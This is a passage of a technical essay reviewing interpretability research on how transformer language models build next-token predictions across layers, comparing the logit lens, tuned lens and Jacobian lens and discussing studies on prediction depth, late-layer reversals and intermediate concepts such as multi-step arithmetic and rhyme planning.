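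Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. The same objection applies to the depth scores. It seems plausible, so the dividing line may vary between questions. Csordás and colleagues also found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps, so the architecture allows this.

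### Early layers as statistical guessers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the early layers, which have no prediction in the stage account, do make one based mainly on how common each word is. They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text, and sorted the top token at each layer by its frequency.

After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the model's final output. By the final layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of the common tokens that ranked first after the first layer, and nearly all of the rare ones. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". They argue that when a model has little information about the context, it does best to predict common words, which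 later layers replace with words that fit.

However, the translator would produce the same pattern even if the model made no prediction. Suppose the hidden state contained no information about the text. The translator's best output would then be the average distribution at every position. If "the" has the highest average probability, at 5%, it will be the top token at every position, even though it is the correct token at only one position in 20. So a common word can be the top token far more often than it appears in the text, even when the lens's average probabilities are exactly right.

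Gupta and colleagues checked whether the lens was biased. The probability it gave to common tokens was comparable to their probability in the final output. They also retrained the lens with the updates for the most common token cut by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated the lens's predictions at early layers. They conclude that the result reflects the information in the early hidden states rather than a bias of the lens. That seems right, but a hidden state can contain little information without the model itself guessing "the". To show that the model makes this guess, someone would have to remove the preference for common words from an early hidden state and see whether later layers depended on it.

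Gupta and colleagues also tested the tuned lens against the model's behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D rose to the top of the lens's predictions in the first half of Pythia-6.9B, and the choice between them came later. The researchers then took the hidden state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The switch came at about the depth where the lens's top tokens were first all valid options.

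This is good evidence that the tuned lens can locate a real change in what the model is about to output. It is weaker evidence about the letters' role before the switch. After an early insertion, the model can still use attention to retrieve the letters from the prompt, so it could recover whether or not it was already keeping a list of candidates.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the lens?

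Lad and colleagues see little progress towards a prediction in the first half, while Gupta and colleagues see an early guess that the later layers revise. Lad and colleagues used the logit lens and Gupta and colleagues the tuned lens, and the choice can move the apparent progress from one part of a network to another. In the version of the toy model where every hidden state carries an extra (0, 3) until layer 3 removes it, the KL divergence from the final output, in bits, is:

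| After layer | Logit lens | Lens that subtracts the extra (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Measured with the logit lens, layer 3 accounts for 63% of the fall after layer 1. Removing the constant lowers its share to 17%, even though the model is the same.

Something like this probably happens in Pythia, a model family that both groups studied. Belrose and colleagues found that its tuned-lens perplexity improves with each successive layer, including layers where the logit lens shows almost no progress. The logit lens therefore tends to show a prediction forming later than it does. The tuned lens can show it forming too early, because a translator may do some of the computation that later layers would otherwise do. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens for this reason, since they wanted to know how close each hidden state was to a readable answer,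 not what it would become after more processing.

The two accounts may also be compatible. An early reading of mostly common words is better than the logit lens's nonsense, but it contains little about the particular text. The early layers could therefore support a weak guess at the next token while mostly computing features.

Changing the lens won't settle every disagreement. Gupta and colleagues describe the later layers as the ones that integrate context. But in Llama 3.1 70B, attention's updates shrink sharply after the middle of the network, and erasing the hidden states of earlier tokens in those later layers has little effect on the answer. These results, which don't come from a lens, suggest that attention has brought in most of the context by then, at least on the maths problems that Csordás and colleagues used. The top token could still change in late layers, since a layer can replace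 "the" with "trumpet" using information that attention brought in twenty layers earlier.

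## When does an individual prediction settle, and do later layers ever make it worse?

The average probability across many tokens can rise steadily from layer to layer even if no individual prediction does. Suppose a 48-layer model predicts 480 tokens, and the probability of its final choice for each token jumps from 0 to 100% at a single layer. If ten tokens jump at each layer, the average rises by about two percentage points per layer. Many of the curves that researchers cite as evidence for iterative inference are averages of this kind, so we have to follow predictions one at a time to find out whether they improve steadily, jump, or get worse near the end.

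### The layer where the top guess stops changing

Belrose and colleagues define the *prediction depth* of a prompt as the number of layers after which the model's top token stops changing. Suppose that in a 12-layer model, the top token for "Miles Davis plays the" is "thing" after layers 1 to 3, "trumpet" after layers 4 to 10, "horn" after layer 11 and "trumpet" again after layer 12. The prediction depth is 12, even though "trumpet" first became the top token after layer 4.

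The measure also ignores how narrow the lead was. If "horn" led by only 31% to 30% at layer 11, the top token could change with hardly any change in the distribution. Gupta and colleagues use a looser version, the last layer at which the eventual token's rank crosses a threshold, such as the top five. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) replaces ranks with an average layer number, weighted by how much each layer changes the surprisal (the negative log probability) of the word that actually comes next. If the surprisal falls by 1 bit at layer 10 and by 3 bits at layer 20, this "resolution depth" is 17.5. The paper uses it to predict how long people take to read the word.

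In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) followed the tokens generated by six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. In most of the models, the tokens settled late. But Hu used the logit lens, so some of the delay may come from the format of the middle layers rather than from the predictions.

We would expect predictions to settle with some regularity even without any refinement. *The Depth of a Prediction* cites work by Lioubashevski and colleagues, who found that a model's top-ranked token settles first, then the second-ranked, then the third, even in untrained networks. A likely reason is that, among many random numbers, the gap between the largest and second largest is usually wider than the gap between the second and third, so small updates swap the lower ranks more easily.

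### Do hard questions settle later?

Early-exit systems save computation by stopping once a prediction looks settled, which works only if easy inputs settle in early layers. To test whether prediction depth reflects difficulty, Belrose and colleagues compared it with *iteration learned*, the earliest training step after which the model's answer to a question no longer changes.

They used Pythia-12B, which has 143 evenly spaced training checkpoints available, and gave it multiple-choice questions from eleven tasks. They worked out when the model's answer to each question became fixed during training, then read the finished model layer by layer to get the prediction depth. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation between the two was positive on every task, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. It was higher than the logit lens's correlation on eight of the eleven. Five of the tasks show the range:

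| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 0.59 | −0.34 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 0.16 | 0.35 |

The logit lens's negative values on those two tasks probably come from inaccurate readings of the middle layers, since the tuned lens gives a clear positive correlation on the same questions. Taken literally, the negative values would mean that predictions settle in later layers for questions the model learned earlier.

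Neither measure depends on whether the model is right. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, Pythia-12B scored 21.4%, which is worse than guessing, yet the correlation was 0.50. So the result is about when an answer becomes stable, and it doesn't show that the model takes more layers to reach the correct answer.

The correlation could arise because the top two options are nearly tied on some questions, even if hard questions take no extra computation. If the final model gives two options 51% and 49%, a small change from another training step or another layer can swap their order. If the split is 99% to 1%, the answer will tend to settle early both in training and across layers. Comparing questions with the same final margin would separate this effect from real differences in how much computation a question takes.

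Belrose and colleagues took prediction depth from Baldock and colleagues, who had found the same correlation between depth and difficulty in image classifiers. Prediction depth is therefore useful for ranking examples by difficulty, but it doesn't distinguish a model that revises a guess from one that builds up features.

### GPT-2 finds "plasma" at the last moment

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a short text about the word "plasma". The first sentence mentions that when people say plasma, they sometimes mean a state of matter. The second begins "Other times, when people say", and the next word is "plasma" again. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but "plasma" ranked low in the logit lens until the very last layers.

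This surprised nostalgebraist, because the words "when people say" appear twice and the model only has to copy what came after them the first time. Another test used a text that kept repeating itself. Even after several repetitions, the pattern showed up only in readings from the upper half of the network.

Attention heads called induction heads can do this kind of copying. An induction head finds an earlier place where the same words occurred and copies the token that followed. A single head could therefore write "plasma" into the hidden state in one step. If that happened here, the late layers replaced the earlier guess instead of refining it. This would be compatible with the loss-lowering claim, since the loss would still fall. But it wouldn't fit iterative inference, because the update would be neither small nor based on the earlier guess.

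This example covers only one sentence and one lens, though. The hidden state could have held "plasma" for many layers in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Yom Din and colleagues found that a learned matrix recovers GPT-2's final token much earlier than the logit lens does, so a tuned lens might show "plasma" at an earlier layer.

### One layer where most answers appear

The jump can also come at the same layer for most questions. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four instruction-tuned models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. At every layer, they used the logit lens to rank the answer letters A to D. They define the hard decision layer as the one where the average rank of the model's eventual choice improves the most.

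Every curve has a steepest step, so the definition will always pick out some layer. The interesting results are how steep the step was and how little it moved. For Qwen3-4B, it was at layer 25 on all four datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was at layer 18 on three. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, the accuracy of the readings changed as follows:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy just before | At the layer | Final |
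|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Averaging can't have created these jumps, because the average would have risen gradually if each question had settled at a different layer. In Qwen, most answers must have become readable at layer 25. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that the model essentially selects its answer there and that one could remove the later layers with little loss in performance. Their conclusion fits Qwen, but Llama gained another 14 to 17 percentage points after its hard decision layer on three of the datasets.

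On the fourth, a set of graduate-level questions called SuperGPQA, Llama's layer moved to 23 and the accuracy of its readings then fell from 41% to 32%. The drop suggests that later layers made the answers worse, but with only 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of about five points. The drop also disappeared after fine-tuning, when the layer went back to 18 and accuracy rose from there to the last layer.

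A sudden jump in the readings also doesn't show that the model computed the answer at that layer. It may have computed the answer earlier, at the position of the option's text, with layer 25 only moving the matching letter to the final position. Or the answer may already have been present in another format. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal point out that middle layers might represent an option as "b" or "second", which their ranking of capital letters would miss.

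In another experiment, when the options were labeled with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy at layer 25 was only 57%, and the later layers raised it to 77%. With capital letters, the later layers added two percentage points on the same questions. So how much of the work seems to happen after the "decision" depends on how the model has to write its answer.

### Do longer family stories take more layers?

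The logit lens showed some larger models reaching plausible answers at earlier layers on short family stories than on long ones, although Csordás and colleagues found no effect of difficulty on other tasks. Curth and colleagues also tested for an effect of difficulty without using a lens. They changed one relationship in a story, for example from "brother" to "uncle", so that the model gave a different answer. Then they restored the original hidden state at one layer and one position, and measured how much this brought back the original answer. If restoring the changed word's hidden state at layer 20 no longer brings it back, later positions must already contain the relevant information from that word.

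In longer stories, information left the changed word at earlier layers. It also tended to reach the final position earlier, which would leave more layers for working out the answer. Curth and colleagues used only about 30 stories for each model and length, and information didn't reach the final position earlier when the stories contained a wider range of relationships. This is moderate evidence that pretrained models start combining information sooner when there is more to combine.

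Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either updating all the weights or adding small low-rank changes to the attention weights only. In the fully updated models, correct answers appeared at later layers for longer stories, as we would expect if the model worked through the steps in order. But these models lost their general ability to predict text, and they did worse on stories longer than those in training. The models with limited updates handled those longer stories, but their correct answers appeared at about the same layer regardless of story length.

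Curth and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining makes models less likely to spread a calculation over their layers in this way, because a general language model needs some of those layers for other tasks, such as joining word fragments.

### When the middle layers answer better

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for cases where a model's middle layers give a better answer than its final layer. They gave 11 models prompts containing up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new item to classify. The labels in each prompt were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, for example with "positive" and "negative" swapped on every review.

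They read each layer with the logit lens on 14 datasets. For tasks with two labels, they counted a reading as correct if the right label's probability was higher than its median across the dataset. This corrects for a general preference for one label, but it also means that a middle layer can count as correct even when the right label isn't its top token.

In the early layers, accuracy rose similarly whether the examples were correct or wrong. After what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. The next table shows the model's average accuracy with and without its late layers. Removing them is equivalent to applying the logit lens at the cut-off.

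| Model | Wrong examples: whole model | Wrong examples: late layers removed | Correct examples: whole model | Correct examples: late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The improvement in GPT-J is about five times its standard error, but in GPT-NeoX it is smaller than the standard error. The harm done by late layers therefore varies a good deal between models, at least at the cut-offs used here.

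In GPT-J, the harm came from attention. Removing only the late attention heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, while removing only the late MLPs left it at 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call false induction heads, which attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads, chosen using a toy dataset, shrank the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets. Accuracy fell only slightly when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped. The rest of the model ran normally, so we can't dismiss the reversal as an artefact of the lens.

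Belrose and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer readings with the tuned lens, because the logit lens works badly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They found the same reversal in BLOOM-560M and in the GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. On SICK, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with wrong examples peaked at 40% to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer.

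The middle layers do well here partly because they can predict the label with very little information from the examples. "Positive" and "Negative" are ordinary words, and a model can match them to a film review without being shown how. When Halawi and colleagues replaced these labels with "A" and "B" on a set of film reviews, stopping early no longer gave better-than-random accuracy. So the middle layers' prediction is based on what the words normally mean, and the later layers replace it with one based on the labelling in the prompt.

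### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that later layers also suppress correct answers when nothing in the prompt is misleading. They tested 12 Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on letter-counting prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". On 10,000 prompts whose correct answers were split equally among one, two and three, the base models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

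The hidden states nevertheless contained the count. Datta and colleagues trained linear probes on them and tested the probes on words that hadn't appeared in training. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% at most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was consistently below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to give its answer, so some of the information seems to get lost between those two positions.

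They then used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last attention block and the last MLP widened this gap by about 9 and 8 percentage points, and the MLP one layer earlier widened it by about 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP widened it by about 7.5 points, which was nearly all of the effect. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed much the same pattern.

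These numbers are weaker evidence of suppression than they seem. Datta and colleagues calculated them only on prompts that the model got wrong, where the wrong digit must end up more probable than the correct one. In the early layers, the lens may give hardly any probability to either digit, so the gap between them starts near zero and has to grow somewhere. The gap can also grow while the correct digit becomes more likely. If the correct digit rises from 5% to 20% and the wrong one from 5% to 50%, the gap widens by 30 percentage points.

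Datta and colleagues also ran a patching experiment, in which they inserted hidden states from one prompt into another. One attention head in Qwen2.5-3B made the correct answer less likely, by 10% to 15% on their scale. They say the head is in the final layer, but they also place it in layer 32 of 36.

The study shows that the model contains useful information about spelling but fails to use it. The probes don't show that the model had counted the letters, since a linear probe could add up the letters in each word fragment itself. Halawi and colleagues read the right labels with the model's own unembedding, which is better evidence that the middle layers held something like an answer.

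### Can a wrong answer be a better prediction?

Models are trained to predict text, and the best prediction is sometimes a false statement. Suppose a prompt contains 40 film reviews, all with the wrong labels, and then a positive review. If the pattern continues, the next label will be "negative". A middle layer that gives "negative" a probability of 40% has a loss of 1.32 bits on that label, while a final layer that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits. The late layers have made the next-token prediction much better, even though they have made the answer to the classification task worse.

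Some of Halawi and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the specific wrong label that continued the pattern, rather than making random errors. They also gave the examples random labels, where the best a text predictor can do is spread its probability over the labels. With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, compared with 28 points when the labels were consistently wrong. To test the explanation directly, someone could measure each layer's loss on the label that continues the pattern. If that loss fell in the late layers while accuracy also fell, the result would support the loss-lowering claim.

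A similar argument may apply to counting. Suppose the hidden state contains weak evidence that a word has two of some letter, enough to favour "2" over "1" by two to one. If "1" is four times as common as "2" after such phrases in ordinary text, "1" is still the better prediction, by two to one. That answer will often be wrong on a test with equal numbers of each count. We can only guess whether "1" is that common in the training text, and the argument doesn't justify the error if the model could have counted the letters properly.

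The format of a prompt can have the same effect. On the longest family stories, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning gave the right answer up to 50% of the time at middle layers but only 10% at the end, where its top token was often a row of underscores. That is a reasonable guess after "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" if the text is a worksheet with blanks to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the drop came partly from the model's later training, which had tuned it to a different format from their plain stories. In almost all their models, the last layers also moved some probability away from family words in general. The researchers suggest that this may improve calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right.

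Late reversals can also make the output correct. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a 28-layer model not to use a particular word. According to the logit lens, the word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21 and then rose sharply. It kept rising when the model disobeyed, but when the model obeyed, it peaked around layer 25 and then fell. In the cases where the model obeyed, stopping it at layer 25 would have made the forbidden word more likely. The last layers improved the answer in these cases, but the readings did not converge steadily, because they first moved towards the forbidden word.

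## What do the middle layers hold besides a guess at the next token?

Because later positions read the hidden state at position 5 through attention, training shapes it partly to lower their losses as well. The gradient of the total loss with respect to that hidden state is a sum:

∂L/∂h₅ = ∂L₅/∂h₅ + ∂L₆/∂h₅ + ∂L₇/∂h₅ + …

L₅ is the loss on token 6, and the later loss terms train the layers to store information that helps predict the tokens after it. If the completeness claim is true, the layers store very little of this information. The skipping experiments on Llama 3.1 70B are evidence against that claim, since the early layers had large effects on later tokens, but the experiments don't show what the layers store.

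*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, gives an example. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model recognises the name at "Jordan", and its MLPs look up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago". Neither is a likely next word after "Michael Jordan". Which fact will be useful depends on the words that follow, so the model stores several, and attention later brings "basketball" to the position of "of".

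A lens that predicts the next token accurately would show a word like "plays" at "Jordan" and leave out "basketball". The logit lens sometimes reveals a stored fact, as it did when it showed "France" at "Tower". The tuned lens is less likely to, because it is trained to match the model's output, and moving probability from "plays" to "basketball" would make the match worse.

### A lens that includes later tokens

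In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is designed to pick up this kind of content.

They start with the hidden state at layer l and position t and ask what would happen if it changed slightly. The change would pass through the remaining layers and alter the final hidden state at position t and, through attention, at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect for very small changes. Each of its entries gives the rate at which one number in the final hidden state responds to one number in the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

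J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

To read a hidden state h at layer l, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

J-lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm( J(l) h ) )

The hidden state is a column vector in this formula, so the unembedding W_U comes first. If J(l) were the identity, the result would be the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt includes effects specific to that prompt. A hidden state that represents a spider might raise the probability of "8" when the prompt asks about legs, but it raises the probability of "spider" in many other contexts, so the averaged Jacobian links the state more strongly to "spider".

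A hidden state can hold information that affects a later position but not the prediction at its own. Suppose each hidden state in the toy model has a third number, which the unembedding ignores but which attention at a later position copies into the first entry of that position's hidden state. Suppose also that the remaining layers add nothing at the current position. If the hidden state there is (0.75, 1.5, 3), the logit lens ignores the 3 and gives "London" a probability of 0.59 and "Paris" 0.13, which matches the model's actual prediction for the next token.

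The J-lens averages the effects on the current and later positions equally, which turns the state into (1.875, 0.75, 1.5) and gives "Paris" 0.70 and "London" 0.07. Both readings are correct, because the model is about to output "London" and has also stored something that will make "Paris" more likely later.

| Lens | Map before the unembedding | What a high score for a word means |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | The model would predict the word next if the remaining layers added nothing |
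| Tuned lens | Trained to match the model's next-token output | The hidden state contains enough information to expect that the model will predict the word next |
| Jacobian lens | Average effect of small changes, now and later | More of what this hidden state contains would, on average, make the word more likely now or later |

The reviewer says the J-lens differs from a trained map because the trained map learns correlations. When the model represents "spider" and the question is about legs, "8" usually follows, so a trained map learns to output "8" directly. A Jacobian instead measures the effect of increasing "spider" by a tiny amount, too small to trigger the rest of the calculation.

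This is only partly right, because a Jacobian includes any linear calculation in the later layers. In the toy model where layer 3 undoes a rotation and then applies another matrix, the Jacobian is exactly the product of those steps, so the J-lens would show the final answer after layer 2, just as the tuned lens does. The J-lens can reveal an intermediate step only when the later calculation mostly disappears from the average because it is nonlinear or varies from prompt to prompt.

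### Counting in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply," and it counted to five. In the middle layers, the J-lens showed words for the task and its progress, including "counting", "halfway" and "done", along with words related to introspection. Neither "halfway" nor "done" appears in the prompt or the output. In the last few layers, the readings switched to the token the model was about to produce.

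The contrast is sharper when the model has to do two unrelated tasks at once. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to silently calculate 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the hidden state at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". The top words went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven", before the last layers switched to "edly", the rest of the word. That next token was easy to predict, and the calculation did not help predict it.

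This is direct evidence against the completeness claim, although the model was instructed to do the extra work. We can't tell from examples like this how much of that work a model does on ordinary text.

One of their measurements does use ordinary text. They checked how often the J-lens's top word at one position was still the top word at nearby positions, compared with the rate expected if the positions were shuffled. The top word persisted much more often in the middle layers. A guess at the next token should change from word to word, so this persistence suggests that these layers hold something about the wider text, such as its topic.

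This pattern doesn't extend to the whole network. Gurnee and colleagues found that the readings were mostly noise up to about 38% of the model's depth, and increasingly matched the next token from about 92%. They leave open whether the early layers hold nothing that could be put into words, or hold something that could but in a form that an average Jacobian can't recover.

The J-lens also failed to show some information that the model was using. When Claude continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But the J-lens showed no numbers at any position in the prompt. When Claude was asked how many characters a line had, the J-lens showed numbers at twenty positions, and Claude answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to "65", but a similar swap did not change where Claude broke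 its lines. A middle layer can therefore hold information that neither a next-token reading nor the J-lens reveals.

### Which lens finds an intermediate step?

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts where the model has to work out a concept that neither appears in the prompt nor is the next token. They checked how highly each lens ranked that concept. The J-lens did best on all six sets and the tuned lens did worst. The J-lens was only modestly better than the logit lens on two-step factual questions but much better on others, including the order of operations in arithmetic.

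On one question whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, which looks like an early guess that never needed revising.

These tests favour a lens that doesn't predict the next token. In two of the six sets, the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a more accurate tuned lens was less likely to find the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues instead measured how well each lens matched the model's next-token output, the order reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst, behind the logit lens, through most of the network.

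They also found that in the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector b. Since b is the same for every text, the better predictions in those layers provide little information about what the model has computed from a particular text.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on a smaller model, Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave plausible next words such as "been" and "not". "Spider" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to layer 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher. This is only one prompt, but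 it shows how next-token readings can look like gradual refinement while the model is also identifying the animal the sentence is about.

### Swapping one intermediate step for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these concepts by exchanging them. Each row of W_U J(l) gives a direction in the hidden state for one word, which they call its J-lens vector. To exchange "spider" for "ant", they put the two vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute:

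c = V†h

h′ = h + V( σ(c) − c )

V†, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each vector needed to reproduce the part of h that lies in the plane of the two vectors, and σ swaps the two amounts. If the hidden state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of h at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the intermediate concept "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's top answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one of the same kind produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

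Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept, such as "France", with swapping the answer itself, such as "Paris", at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against another explanation, that the vector for "France" might overlap with the vector for "Paris", so that swapping in "France" also adds some "Paris" and gives the model its answer without a second step. If the swaps had worked only in that way, both kinds should have taken effect at the same depth.

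In another experiment, the researchers built the direction for a concept, such as China, without the J-lens. They averaged the hidden states over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split this direction into a part built from 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it gave the new answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when they kept the concept's J-lens part at its original values.

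The same concept can also serve several later calculations. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's short summary of the research, argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at twice the strength.

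When Opus 4.5 worked on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the J-lens ranking at the final position around layer 71. The second, 42, followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, came only in the final layers. In a patching experiment, the intermediate results affected the answer at the same depths.

These results are hard to describe as refining a next-token guess. The model uses 21 as a number to double, not as a rough estimate of 49. Although the calculation serves the next-token prediction, the middle layers hold its inputs rather than an early version of its output. This is what the representation view of deep networks would suggest.

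### English words on the way to a Chinese answer

A middle layer can also hold the answer in a different language from the output. Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that the middle layers of Llama 2 decode to English when the model translates between other languages. Gurnee and colleagues cite this as a parallel to an example of their own, in which they asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When they swapped these English words for "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long".

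The reviewer suggests two ways such results could mislead. The unembedding vectors for English words may be longer, perhaps because English is more common in the training text, which would rank those words higher. The English and Chinese vectors for "big" are also probably similar. Different lengths can't explain why the swap worked, but this similarity could, since swapping the English words would also change the Chinese one.

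Even if the model does go through English, this is weaker evidence against the completeness claim than the arithmetic is. The English word "big" is a poor guess at the next token of a Chinese answer, but it could be a draft of that answer that the last layers only have to translate. A supporter of iterative inference could reasonably count that translation as refinement.

### Planning a rhyme ahead of its line

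In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. The newer research tests the same ability in Sonnet 4.5 with the J-lens. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line.

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the planned word "fight" with "light". The model then ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The model was evidently using the planned word to choose the words leading up to it.

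In this case the hidden state does hold a prediction, but of a token several positions away. A lens trained to predict the next token would be wrong if it output "fight" at the start of the line, since the correct next word there is "Prepared". One could broaden the completeness claim to cover predictions of any later token. The claim would then be much easier to defend but nearly trivial, because language models learn to store information only if it helps predict some token in the training text.

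### Can the model manage without this content?

The strongest test of the completeness claim would remove everything except the next-token guess from the hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues ran a limited version of this test. At each position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a band of middle layers. They kept any vector whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the immediate prediction stayed largely intact.

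In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. On text like that used in pretraining, the model's next-token predictions changed much less at most positions. Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries and sonnets.

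The model coped with the removal much better on maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace what the middle layers would otherwise have to hold.

So the completeness claim fails for tasks that need several steps, but something close to it could still be true of many easy tokens. The experiment can't establish that, because it leaves most of the hidden state in place. The J-lens vectors active at any one time account for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states, and the rest could include a lot of other information that ordinary prediction depends on, such as grammar or line length.

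### Concepts without a token of their own

The J-lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it can't directly name a concept that takes several tokens. The reviewer's example is the number twenty-two, which many models split into two digits but probably still represent as a single quantity. This may explain some of the failed swaps. Swaps failed most often when the original concept had barely shown up in the J-lens reading, and number words were the worst case. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that don't match their tokens.

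A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate to each other. If a reading contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell whether the model has connected the eight legs to the spider. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both limits and propose ways to derive vectors for phrases.

The choice of vocabulary affects what a lens can find. Working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, the reviewer applied the J-lens to Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, which has single tokens for several Chinese phrases. The lens showed some of these, meaning roughly "what does this mean" and "this sentence", after ambiguous text such as puns and lines of poetry. When the researchers pushed the hidden states away from these tokens, the model missed the ambiguity more often. For example, it treated "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a remark about breakfast and listed the benefits of eggs.

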